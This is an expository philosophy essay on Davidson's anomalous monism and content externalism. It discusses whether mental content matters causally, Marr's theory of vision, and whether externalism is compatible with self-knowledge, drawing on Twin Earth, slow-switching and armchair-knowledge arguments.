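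Gibbons rejects step 3 instead. If no two physical objects can be in the same place at the same time, it doesn't follow that the cup on this shelf couldn't have been on another one. Similarly, thoughts with different contents may always be different thoughts, even though each of them could have had another content. Davidson's remark about two mental events commits him only to the claim that thoughts with different contents are different thoughts. He could therefore have kept the remark and denied step 3, although he didn't say he was doing so.

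Gibbons also compares a thought with a table. A piece of wood is a table partly because of what its maker intended, and the maker may be far away or dead. But the table is in the room, and it is hard to see what it could be except the wood. If someone had made the same object purely as a decoration, it would have existed without being a table. Gibbons thinks Oscar's thought is an event in his brain that could likewise have occurred without being about water.

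The argument depends less on externalism than it first seems. Many internalists think a brain event has its content because of its connections with other events in the same brain. Those connections could have been different, so the event could have had a different content. These internalists must therefore reject either token identity or step 3, even if the content is entirely narrow.

In a note, Burge (1979) considers a comparison like Gibbons's, on which thoughts are sentences written in the brain. Since a written sentence could have meant something else in another language, perhaps a thought could have had another content too. Burge replies that we can identify a sentence by its spelling, without knowing what it means, but we can't assume that we can identify a thought apart from its content, because that is what the two sides disagree about. The same reply works against the comparison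 with a table, since we can identify the table as a piece of wood.

Buchanan and Grzankowski, in *The Essence of the Mental*, share Burge's intuition that a thought could not have lacked its content. They compare thoughts with pains, following Kripke, who found it obvious that a particular pain could not have existed without being painful. Richard Boyd's proposal keeps the intuition by holding that brain states constitute mental states without being identical to them, as a lump of clay constitutes a statue. Buchanan and Grzankowski object that a physicalist should still be able to say which physical thing the statue is. They suggest that there are more physical things than we usually count. Alongside a brain state that could have lacked its content, there may be another physical state that could not have lacked it, and this second state would be the thought.

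That is a lot to accept for the sake of an intuition about what thoughts could have been like, and Gibbons's denial of step 3 is simpler. But Davidson could accept Boyd's proposal with little change to his view. He would have to give up the claim that every mental event is a physical event, but he could still hold that nothing non-physical is needed to make up a mental event. The proposal also weakens Gibbons's argument from the glass of water, because two complete causes are less of a coincidence if one is made up of the other.

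### Whether it matters that the cause is a belief

If Oscar's belief is a brain event, it can move his arm the way any brain event can. Davidson needs beliefs to have such effects, because he argued in 1963 that reasons explain actions by causing them. Oscar might want a drink and also want to clear the table. Either desire would make sense of his picking up the glass, but he may act on only one. Davidson thought Oscar's reason was whichever desire caused the movement.

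Davidson's critics ask whether the event's being a belief about water affects what it causes. When a soprano's high note shatters a glass, the pitch matters but the meaning of the word she is singing doesn't. Ted Honderich made the objection in 1982 with the example of green fruit on a scale. The fruit's weight affects the reading but its colour doesn't, and Honderich thought this was because a strict law connects the weight with the reading. But according to anomalous monism, only the physical properties of Oscar's belief figure in strict laws. Its being about water therefore seems as irrelevant to his arm's movement as the fruit's colour is to the reading. Ernest Sosa made a similar objection, and Kim added that a sufficient physical explanation of the movement seems to leave nothing for the mental properties to explain. Philosophers call the view that the mental has no effects epiphenomenalism.

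Honderich's test is too strict. A scale can stick, so the law connecting the fruit's weight with the scale's reading has exceptions, and by his standard the weight would be irrelevant too. Relevance also depends on which effect we want to explain. The fruit's colour, for example, may catch a customer's eye, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out. But rejecting the test does not show that content is more like the weight than the colour.

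Davidson replied in *Thinking Causes*, published with papers by Kim, McLaughlin and Sosa in *Mental causation* (Heil and Mele, 1993). He held that one event causes another however we describe them, and denied that events cause things "by virtue of" their properties. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Causation* (2003) explains that, on this view, asking whether Oscar's belief moved his arm by being mental or physical is like asking whether it did so by being described in English or German.

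The critics can ask their question without using the phrase Davidson disliked. They agree that putting the fruit on the scale moved the pointer, however we describe that event. But the fruit's weight helps explain why the pointer moved so far, and its colour does not. So Davidson still has to explain why it is informative to hear that Oscar believed there was water in the glass.

The first of Davidson's two answers was that rough laws can support explanations. Anomalous monism rules out only strict laws about the mental, so it allows the rough law that thirsty people who believe water is within reach usually reach for it. Critics suspect that such a law holds only because of underlying physical laws, which provide the real explanation. But the same is true of rough laws about earthquakes and hurricanes, and few people conclude that earthquakes as such never affect buildings.

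Davidson's other answer used supervenience. If Oscar had not believed that there was water in the glass, something physical would have been different, and physical differences affect what events cause. He therefore concluded that "psychological properties make a difference to the causal relations of an event".

*Can counterfactuals save mental causation?* argues that this reasoning is invalid because chains of "if" statements about what would have happened are not generally reliable. Suppose that if Ruth had won the lottery, she would have left her job, and that if she had left her job, she would have been short of money. It doesn't follow that if she had won the lottery, she would have been short of money. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that Davidson seems to have the dependence the wrong way round. People who accept supervenience usually think that physical differences explain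 mental ones, which leaves the mental with no additional causal role.

Externalism weakens the argument further. Davidson had to count a thinker's past among the physical facts on which the mental supervenes. So two thinkers who differ mentally may differ physically only in their pasts. Oscar and Twin Oscar differ in this way, yet their arms move identically.

### What would have happened otherwise

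Ernest Lepore and Barry Loewer proposed in 1987 to settle whether a property matters by asking what would have happened without it. On their account, one event's having property F brings about another event's having property G if

1. the first event causes the second;
2. the first event has F and the second has G;
3. if the first event had not had F, the second would not have had G;
4. F and G are independent, so that neither logically guarantees the other.

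Suppose Oscar's belief that there is water in a glass causes his hand to move towards it. If he had not believed this, perhaps because he had just emptied the glass, his hand would have stayed where it was. So his hand moved because he had a belief with that content. Davidson can accept this, because rough laws are enough to support claims about what would have happened.

An opponent may object that this comparison changes too much, because emptying the glass would also have changed Oscar's brain. A fairer test, they may say, would remove the content but keep his brain physically the same, and in that case his hand would still have moved. Lepore and Loewer answer that the same test would make the physical properties irrelevant too, because Oscar would still have reached for the glass if his belief had taken a slightly different physical form.

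Louise Antony denied in 1991 that the two cases are alike. In her view, if the mental is lawless, nothing determines what a belief would have caused in a different physical form. This objection would be strong if Davidson had denied that there are any laws about the mental, but he denied only strict ones. A rough law is enough to expect that Oscar would still have reached for the glass.

Even so, the account supports less than an externalist might want. When we ask what Oscar would have done without his belief, we naturally imagine that his glass is empty, not that he grew up among lakes of XYZ. The answer shows that having the belief affects what he does, but not that it matters whether the belief is about H2O or XYZ, which is the part of its content that depends on his surroundings.

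### Causes that are here and now

Stephen Stich objected in 1983 that explanations of behaviour should mention only what is currently happening inside the body. Fodor (1980) had similar reasons for asking psychologists to ignore the outside world. Dretske illustrated the problem with a vending machine. A coin is a genuine quarter only if a United States mint produced it, but the machine responds only to the coin's present physical features, so a good counterfeit works just as well. Similarly, Oscar's muscles respond to signals from his nerves, and those signals would be the same if he had learned the word "water" on Twin Earth.

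Some philosophers responded that it is narrow content that causes behavior. Others point out that we often cite causes identified partly by things outside them. We say that a mosquito bite made someone's arm swell, although nothing is a mosquito bite unless a mosquito caused it. The explanation is good because mosquito bites reliably come with something in the skin that makes it swell. In Oscar's surroundings, beliefs about water come just as reliably with brain states that move his hand towards glasses of water. But the comparison may only confirm Stich's suspicion, since the same substance in the skin would have caused the same swelling if a syringe had put it there.

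Another response distinguishes explaining a movement from explaining an action. A physiologist can explain why Oscar's arm moved forward thirty centimetres, but to explain why he was trying to get water, we need to mention a belief or desire about water. Twin Oscar made the same movement, but he was trying to get XYZ, so the twins' different thoughts explain different actions. Davidson answered Kim similarly, arguing that a complete physical explanation of why a woman's hand went up would not explain why she was waving to a friend, because only her reasons make that intelligible.

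This response makes the explanation nearly true by definition. Oscar's movement counts as trying to get water because a thought about water caused it. Likewise, putting a genuine quarter into the machine counts as paying and putting in a counterfeit counts as cheating, but the machine delivers the same drink either way. The response also fails Lepore and Loewer's fourth condition, since the movement could not have been an attempt to get water unless a thought about water had caused it. We also sometimes use thoughts to explain purely physical effects, as when Oscar's decision to drink explains why the glass ended up at his lips.

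Macdonald and Macdonald, in *How to be Psychologically Relevant*, separate the question of which events cause which from the question of how thoughts explain what people do. Davidson's theory handles the first question fairly well, because Oscar's belief is a brain event and brain events move arms. The second question remains difficult, because the response from action explains why we mention water but not how the wide part of a content could affect anything.

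### How the past can explain the present

Dretske tried to show that content has a causal role of its own. Pressing a doorbell triggers the ring, but the button rings a bell rather than turning on a light because an electrician wired it that way. Although the wiring was done earlier, it helps to explain what happens each time somebody presses the button.

Dretske thought that beliefs explain behaviour in the second way. An event in Oscar's brain triggers the movement of his hand only because of the event's physical properties. But Dretske took behaviour to be the whole process in which the inner event causes the movement, so we can also ask why this event causes this movement. As a child, Oscar had a brain state that reliably occurred when there was water in front of him. Reaching for the glass on those occasions got him a drink, so his brain came to connect that state with reaching. The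 state came to cause the movement because it indicated water.

Dretske's answer to Stich is attractive because the past that seemed to make content irrelevant becomes part of the explanation. But learning is also a physical process. Drinking changed the connections in Oscar's brain through its effect on his nerves, and XYZ would have had the same effect. Dretske could reply that Oscar would not have learned to reach if the state had not indicated something to drink. That seems right, but he would then be relying on what would have happened otherwise, as Lepore and Loewer do.

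Dretske's account also doesn't explain how Oscar's present belief makes a difference when he reaches for the glass at breakfast, as we ordinarily suppose it does. His brain has been wired for years by then, and the account explains only how something about similar states made a difference when he was two.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Timothy Williamson argued in 2000 that wide states help us understand what people will do beyond the immediate future, because longer actions involve complicated dealings with the environment. Knowing is a wide state, because nobody can know that there is a diamond in a house unless there is one. In one of Williamson's examples, a burglar spends all night searching a house because he knows there is a diamond in it. If he had merely had a true belief that it was there, he might have believed it only because he thought the diamond was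 under the bed, in which case he would have given up after looking there.

The state of Oscar's brain is the best guide to how his hand will move in the next second. But suppose he has left a glass of water somewhere in the house, and we want to predict whether he will still be looking for it in ten minutes. Then it helps to learn that he knows the glass is in the house.

These examples concern the difference between knowing and believing, so they don't yet show that wide content is useful, but a similar case might. Suppose that Oscar and Twin Oscar land beside the same lake of XYZ. Each wants to take home some of what he calls "water", and has a kit that displays a liquid's formula. At first they do the same things. Then each radios home to ask what formula "water" has. Oscar hears that it is H2O and pours his sample away, while Twin Oscar hears that it is XYZ and keeps his. Someone who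 knew which liquid each man wanted could have predicted who would keep his sample without following any of the steps in between.

An internalist could make the same prediction from the men's shared inner state and a separate description of the messages they would receive. That would take more work but leave out no causes. Williamson's approach therefore gives a good reason to keep wide states in psychology, where we rarely know every message a person will receive. It does not show that the wide part of a state causes anything, but that may not matter, since much of what we want from psychology is a rough prediction of what people will do over the next hour or year.

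### Marr's theory of vision

Burge thinks this debate should start from psychologists' success in explaining what people do by what they think, because he trusts those explanations more than general theories of what a cause must be like. Kim replies that the difficulty is how thoughts could affect behaviour if their content depends on distant things, not whether they do. Scientific practice doesn't settle that question, but it can show whether a successful science of the mind uses wide content. Philosophers have argued about this mostly in connection with David Marr's theory of vision.

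Marr, a British neuroscientist, described seeing as a series of steps in which the brain turns the image on the retina into more and more informative representations. To reach for his glass, for example, Oscar has to see how far away it is. His brain can work this out from small differences between the images in his two eyes if it can match each point in one image with the right point in the other. Many matches are possible, and Marr proposed that the visual system chooses between them by relying on two facts about the world. A point on a surface is in only one place at a time, and most surfaces are fairly smooth, so distance usually changes gradually from one part of an image to the next.

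In *Individualism and Psychology* (1986), Burge argued that the psychology of vision identifies visual states partly by what normally causes them. He imagined a person with a visual state that small shadows normally cause, although a thin crack occasionally causes it too. In a world with different optical laws and no such shadows, cracks might normally cause the same inner state. Burge thought the state would represent a shadow in the first world and a crack in the second.

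Gabriel Segal replied in 1989 that Marr's theory would give the state the same content in both worlds, covering both shadows and cracks. The person in the first world would then make no mistake on seeing a crack. As with the frog, the normal cause does not determine how broad the content is. Segal's reading is plausible for the early stages of vision, where the brain is still finding edges and has no obvious need to distinguish a shadow from a crack.

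Frances Egan instead argued in *Must Psychology Be Individualistic?* (1991) that Marr's theory identifies visual states by the computations they take part in, which would be the same in both worlds. In her view, theorists say what the states represent to show how the computations help a creature see in its actual surroundings. Contents assigned for this purpose can be wide without making the theory externalist.

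Whether Egan is right depends on how much Marr's theory is supposed to explain. In a world where most surfaces were jagged, the same computation would often give the wrong distance, and Oscar's hand would miss the glass. So the theory has to mention what surfaces are like if it is meant to explain why his hand reaches the glass, but not if it is meant to explain only why his arm moved as it did. An internalist can accept this and still say that the visual state represents the same distance in both worlds, correctly in ours and wrongly in the jagged one. The facts about surfaces that help explain why vision succeeds therefore need not help determine its content.

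## Whether externalism lets us know our own thoughts

Oscar can say immediately whether he thinks there is water in his glass, without observing his own behavior. Other people have to go by what he says and does. Philosophers use the term "first-person authority" for the presumption that he is right about his own thoughts. But if externalism is true, what Oscar thinks depends partly on the chemical makeup of the water he grew up around, and since he may know nothing about that, perhaps he doesn't know what he thinks.

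People with first-person authority can still be wrong about their own minds. Davidson allowed that people deceive themselves and have unconscious beliefs, and he claimed authority only over a person's present attitudes. Gilbert Ryle denied even this limited authority. He held that we learn about our own minds as we learn about other people's, by observing behaviour, and merely have more opportunity to observe our own. In *Content and Self-Knowledge* (1989), Boghossian replies with the example of a passing thought, "Even lousy composers sometimes write great arias." You know straight away that you thought it, before it has affected your behaviour.

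Woodfield thought externalism did threaten this authority, because another person might be better placed than the thinker to know which thought she was having. Davidson called the result "a transposed image of Cartesian skepticism". Descartes's sceptic knows what she believes but can't tell whether it is true, whereas an externalist may be confident that most of her beliefs about the world are true but unable to tell what those beliefs are.

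The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Externalism and Self-Knowledge* (2013, revised 2024) reports Alex Byrne's 2018 distinction between knowing your own thoughts better than others do and knowing them in a special way. Even if Oscar had to learn about his thoughts by observing himself, he might still know them better than anyone else, since he is always there to observe. Externalism mainly threatens the idea that he has a special way of knowing them, one that needs no investigation of the world.

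### Moved to Twin Earth in his sleep

In 1988 Burge discussed a case of "slow switching", which Boghossian then used to argue that externalists can't explain self-knowledge.

1. Oscar grows up on Earth, and his "water" thoughts are about H2O.
2. One night someone moves him to Twin Earth while he is asleep. The next morning his "water" thoughts are still about H2O, so he is wrong when he thinks that water is coming out of the tap.
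3. He stays for years, drinking XYZ and talking about it with the inhabitants. His "water" thoughts gradually come to be about XYZ.
4. Someone moves him back, and after some more years his "water" thoughts are about H2O again.

Oscar notices none of this. Burge and Davidson both accept that a person's concepts would change in this way.

Boghossian compares Oscar with someone looking at a coin. You can know by looking that you have a dime in your hand, even if you couldn't detect every possible forgery. But if many counterfeit dimes are in circulation, even without your knowledge, you don't know that yours is genuine unless you can rule out that it is counterfeit. Similarly, most of us don't have to rule out that we are thinking about XYZ, but Oscar does, because he has had thoughts about both liquids. He can't rule it out by reflection, so Boghossian concludes that he doesn't know what he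 is thinking.

Boghossian argues that if externalism is true, we can't discover what a thought is about by inspecting it, however carefully. He imagines coins that are all exactly alike, but whose value depends on which mint made them. Nobody could tell what such a coin was worth by inspecting it, and on an externalist view the content of a thought also depends on its history. But Boghossian thinks many internalists have the same problem. Suppose a thought is about water and not gin because of its role in reasoning. We discover a thought's role by seeing what it does over time, so inspecting the thought wouldn't reveal its content either.

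Ted Warfield replied in 1992 that the slow-switching story shows only that some possible people would not know their own thoughts. Peter Ludlow answered that such switches really happen. "Chicory" and "endive" have swapped meanings between American and British English, so an American who moves to Britain may gradually come to mean something different by "endive" without noticing.

Kevin Falvey and Joseph Owens gave a better reply in 1994, which also shows what is wrong with the dime comparison. If a forger swapped your dime for a counterfeit, you would still believe, wrongly, that you had a dime. But if Oscar's thought were about XYZ instead of H2O, his belief about what he was thinking would change too, and would still be right, because he would use the same concept in the thought and in the belief about it.

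### Judgements that contain the thought they are about

Burge had explained how this can be so. According to the University of Notre Dame's *Burge on 'basic self-knowledge'* (2004), he took Descartes's "I am thinking" as his model and extended it to thoughts with a particular content. If Oscar judges "I am thinking, with this very thought, that water is wet," he must be thinking that water is wet, so making the judgement makes it true. Burge called such judgements self-verifying. Oscar doesn't have to distinguish his thought from similar ones or know what gives it its content. Whichever planet he is on, the judgement and the thought it contains are about the same liquid.

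Boghossian points out that few judgements are self-verifying in this way. "I believe that writing requires concentration" is not, because a person can consider the idea without believing it. The same goes for judgements about what we want or fear. "I just now thought that writing requires concentration" is not self-verifying either, because thinking something now doesn't make it true that one thought it a moment ago. Boghossian thinks knowledge of what we have just thought is much more typical of self-knowledge than the cases Burge explains.

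This matters less than it may seem, because externalism makes it no harder to tell believing from wondering. It raises a doubt about content, and when Oscar says "I believe that water is wet" he specifies that content with the concept he now has. If the move has replaced his old concept, he has no other "water" beliefs to confuse with this one. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Externalism and Self-Knowledge* describes another reading of the story, on which Oscar keeps the old concept and also acquires the new one. He might then report an old belief about H2O using his concept of XYZ, and Burge's model would not rule out that mistake.

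A judgement that can't be false may still not be knowledge. "I am here now" is true whenever anybody says it, but a woman lost in a forest can say it without knowing where she is. Burge later argued that we have an "entitlement" to self-verifying judgements, a right to rely on them that doesn't depend on having evidence. Most philosophers who think externalism is compatible with self-knowledge concede that Oscar can't tell thoughts about H2O from thoughts about XYZ, but deny that he needs to in order to know what he is thinking. This seems reasonable, since nobody in 1750 could have told them apart, and it would be odd to conclude that nobody then knew they were thinking about water.

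### What Oscar remembers

Boghossian has another argument against Burge, about memory. Suppose Oscar thinks "Water is wet" on his last day on Earth. Years later, on Twin Earth, he learns that someone has moved him, but not when. Burge admits that Oscar may then be unable to say whether his earlier thought was about H2O or XYZ.

1. If Oscar knew something on his last day on Earth, and has forgotten nothing, he still knows it years later.
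2. He has forgotten nothing.
3. Years later, he does not know what he was thinking on that day.
4. So he did not know it on that day either.

In 1997, Anthony Brueckner objected to step 1 because people can lose knowledge without forgetting anything. Suppose a driver knows that there is a barn nearby, and then enters a county full of convincing fake barn fronts. He may no longer know this, although his memory is fine. The move to Twin Earth could deprive Oscar of knowledge in the same way.

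Burge rejects step 3. In his view, memory preserves the content of a past thought, so when Oscar recalls what he was thinking, he still recalls a thought about H2O. He knows what he thought, although he can't compare it with a thought about XYZ. Ludlow argued instead that memories adapt to new surroundings. If Oscar learned on Earth that people can drown in water, remembering on Twin Earth that they can drown in XYZ is useful to him. But then his memory of having loved water as a child becomes false, because as a child he had no thoughts about XYZ. Losing a true memory like this looks like a kind of forgetting, which would make step 2 false. Richardson, in *Slow Switching And The Psychology Of Memory*, complains that both sides have overlooked what scientists know about memory.

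Sanford Goldberg showed in 1999 that the difficulty doesn't depend on memory. Suppose Oscar learns about the moves and realises his word "water" could now refer to either liquid. He can still truly say "I am thinking that water is wet", but it is less clear that he knows what he means. Gary Ebbs thinks anyone who tries to apply this doubt to himself will undermine it, because he has to use the word "water" to state it and so must assume he knows what he is saying. Even if Ebbs is right, Goldberg's case counts against Descartes, who thought no doubt about the outside world could affect our knowledge of our own thoughts.

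### Davidson's attack on the inner theatre

Davidson thought that the whole worry depended on two assumptions:

1. If we identify a thought by its relation to something outside the head, the thought is not wholly in the head.
2. If a thought is not wholly in the head, the thinker can't know it with first-person authority.

Davidson rejected the first with his comparison between thoughts and sunburn. McKinsey (1991), in *Anti-Individualism and Privileged Access*, replies that this defends very little. Oscar may have special access to an event inside him, but for all the comparison shows, he might not be able to tell whether it was a thought or indigestion. But he is supposed to know that he is thinking that water is wet.

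McKinsey is right that the comparison with sunburn isn't enough, as Davidson himself had said. A doctor who examines only the skin can't tell sunburn from an identical condition with another cause. We could solve the doctor's problem by inventing the word "sunnishburn" for any condition of that kind, whatever caused it. Philosophers who give people authority only over narrow content do something similar. Davidson rejected this approach because he wanted to explain how we know our ordinary beliefs.

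Davidson argued instead that a thinker isn't in the doctor's position. The comparison depends on picturing the mind as a theatre, where the self watches a show and identifies its thoughts by how they look. On that picture, thinking means having an object before the mind, and knowing what one thinks means recognising that object. If the object's identity depended on facts outside the theatre, the self could easily mistake it for another. But Davidson had already argued, in his case against inner contents, that there are no such objects, so a person who knows what she thinks has not recognised one. On his view, Oscar's inability to see any difference between a thought about H2O and a thought about XYZ therefore doesn't prevent him from knowing what he thinks.

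This removes a reason for doubting that we know our thoughts without explaining how we know them. Boghossian also concluded that inner observation can't explain self-knowledge, but he found the alternatives no better. He argued that if self-knowledge were based on nothing, it would be hard to see why paying attention to our thoughts helps us know them, or why adults know their own thoughts better than children do.

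### Why a speaker usually knows what she means

Davidson had offered a positive explanation in *First Person Authority* (1984). He complained that other philosophers had only described the difference between knowing one's own mind and knowing someone else's. Followers of Ludwig Wittgenstein said that we apply words like "believes" to other people based on their behaviour, and to ourselves without evidence. But claims made without evidence are not usually more reliable than claims based on it. And if we apply the word on such different grounds, a sceptic can ask why we think it means the same in both cases.

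Davidson imagines that he says "Wagner died happy". Suppose that he and his hearer both know he holds this sentence true, and that he also knows what he means by it. Then he knows what he believes, but his hearer knows this only if she has understood him correctly. So we need to explain why speakers, unlike their hearers, usually know what their words mean. Davidson's explanation uses his externalism.

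1. What a speaker regularly applies her basic words to gives them their meaning.
2. So she can't regularly apply them to the wrong things.
3. An interpreter has to work out from evidence what she is applying them to, and could get this wrong in general.
4. So we must presume that the speaker knows what her words mean, but we need not presume that an interpreter does.
5. Someone who knows what a sentence means, and knows that she holds it true, knows what she believes.

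Davidson illustrates this with two people who speak unrelated languages and have to learn to communicate. The best the speaker can do is apply a limited set of sounds consistently to things they can both see. Nobody else speaks this "language", so he has no other usage to depart from. He may fail to make himself understood, but it makes no sense to suppose that he is generally misusing his own words.

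The obvious objection is to the move from step 2 to step 4, because a guarantee against general error is not the same as knowledge. Davidson says that a speaker who tries to state what her sentence means can do no better than to use the sentence again, for example by saying that her words "Wagner died happy" are true just in case Wagner died happy. But someone who had memorized a foreign sentence without understanding it could say the same sort of thing about it and be right. Davidson's best answer is that knowing what a basic word means is an ability rather than a piece of information. We say that a child knows what "dog" means once she can use it properly, even if she has no theory about what makes it mean *dog*. If knowing a meaning requires only this ability, Davidson has explained something that deserves to be called knowledge of content, although it doesn't include the ability to tell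 twin contents apart.

The explanation is also incomplete because it takes for granted that the speaker knows which sentences she holds true. Davidson admitted that speakers have an advantage over their hearers here too, but he didn't explain it, so he hasn't told us how Ruth knows that she believes the rain will stop and doesn't merely hope so. In addition, step 2 applies only to basic words. The woman who calls llamas "guanacos" regularly misapplies her word, so Davidson has to say that she knows what she means by it because she knows the meanings of the other words she would use to explain it.

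Davidson's account handles switching fairly well. In his first weeks on Twin Earth, Oscar applies "water" to the wrong liquid every day. Davidson accepts that Oscar is wrong, so what counts as "regular" must depend on the word's whole history and not just on the past few weeks. But Oscar is wrong about what is in his glass, not about what he believes. If we ask him what he believes, he says that there is water in the glass, and he does believe that. After some years, his belief and his report will both be about XYZ. There may be a period in between when nothing settles which liquid he means, but his belief and his report will then be indefinite in the same way, so they will still match. Davidson never claimed that people have this authority over their past thoughts.

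Boghossian did not want to accept that we are ignorant of our own minds either. He presented his argument as a paradox, in which acceptable premises lead to an unacceptable conclusion. When he later collected his papers, he still thought nobody had satisfactorily explained how self-knowledge is possible if externalism is true, according to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Content and Justification*.

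### Finding out about water from an armchair

McKinsey's argument concerns what Oscar could work out just by reasoning and reflecting on his own thoughts. It doesn't involve moving anyone between planets.

1. Oscar can know from the armchair that he is thinking that water is wet.
2. That he is thinking this logically implies some claim about the world outside him, such as that water exists.
3. If someone can know a thing from the armchair, he can also know from the armchair whatever it logically implies.
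4. So Oscar can know from the armchair that water exists.
5. But nobody can know from the armchair that water exists.

In *Externalism and Privileged Access are Inconsistent*, McKinsey accepts externalism about how we report thoughts and rejects step 1. His example is Laura, who is thinking that George is inarticulate. Her having this thought implies that George exists, which she can't know from the armchair. So McKinsey denies that she can know from the armchair that she is thinking this about George. On his view, she can know from the armchair only the features that make her thought the one it is, and he argues that these must all be narrow. Davidson would object that this again gives people authority over something other than their ordinary beliefs.

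Externalists usually attack step 2. According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, McKinsey's original paper doesn't specify the claim about the outside world. "Water exists" is a poor candidate, because Burge allowed that someone who had never encountered water could acquire the concept by theorising about hydrogen and oxygen. Jessica Brown and Boghossian suggested a weaker claim, that either water exists or other people have the concept. They added that Oscar knows he has no theories about chemistry. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that nobody has ruled out other ways of acquiring the concept.

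Burge answers that thoughts can depend on the world without logically implying anything about it. If nobody could have had different parents, Oscar couldn't have existed without his mother. But he can know by reflection alone that he exists without being able to deduce that she did. McKinsey objects that externalism would then be trivial, because all of Oscar's thoughts depend on his mother in this way. Brueckner replies, rightly it seems, that Oscar couldn't have had any thoughts without his mother, whereas externalists claim that his thoughts about water depend on something that his other thoughts don't.

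A related answer is that we can't know from the armchair that externalism applies to "water". This directly answers Boghossian and Brown, whose version of the argument requires Oscar to know from the armchair that his thought depends on something outside him. *Incompatibility Arguments and Semantic Self Knowledge* distinguishes their version from McKinsey's. McKinsey agrees that we don't know such things from the armchair, but says he needs only step 3. That is plausible for Laura, since by a rule of logic, nobody can stand in a relation to George unless he exists. But Oscar can't use such a rule to infer "Water exists" from "I am thinking that water is wet" unless his thought relates him to water as Laura's relates her to George. Dry Earth gives us a reason to doubt that it does, since people there seem to have "water" thoughts even though there is no water.

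Martin Davies and Crispin Wright accept steps 1 and 2 for the sake of argument, but deny that Oscar could learn from them that water exists. Suppose you read a thermometer, conclude that the room is 20 degrees, and then reason that the thermometer must be accurate today, since it reads 20 and the room is 20 degrees. You have learned nothing about the thermometer, because you already trusted it when you formed your belief about the temperature. Philosophers say that your warrant (whatever entitles you to a belief) has failed to transmit from the premises to the conclusion. Davies and Wright think that an externalist who grants that Oscar knows he is thinking about water has likewise already assumed that water exists. Wright (2000), in *Replies*, calls this a "worst-case" diagnosis, because he isn't sure that we can know a strong enough form of externalism without empirical evidence.

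Critics reply that this doesn't remove the absurdity. If Oscar needs a warrant for assuming that water exists, he got it either by investigating the world, in which case his knowledge of his own thought isn't armchair knowledge, or from the armchair. Wright accepts the second alternative. He thinks we are entitled by default to assume that nothing odd is going on, just as we are entitled to trust our eyes, until we have a real reason for doubt. This entitlement is far too weak to prove that water exists, which makes the conclusion less shocking. But McKinsey can still object that Oscar shouldn't have even a default entitlement, from the armchair, to assume that water exists.

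Davidson doesn't need Wright's diagnosis. He allowed that people can think about things they have never encountered, so on his view a single thought about water doesn't imply that water exists. He thought that our having thoughts at all implies something much more general, that most of our basic beliefs about the things around us are true. He also conceded that his externalism rests partly on what people are like and how they learn to speak, which nobody finds out without some experience of people. He can therefore reply to the complaint that this general conclusion, too, is more than anyone should be able to learn by reflection alone.
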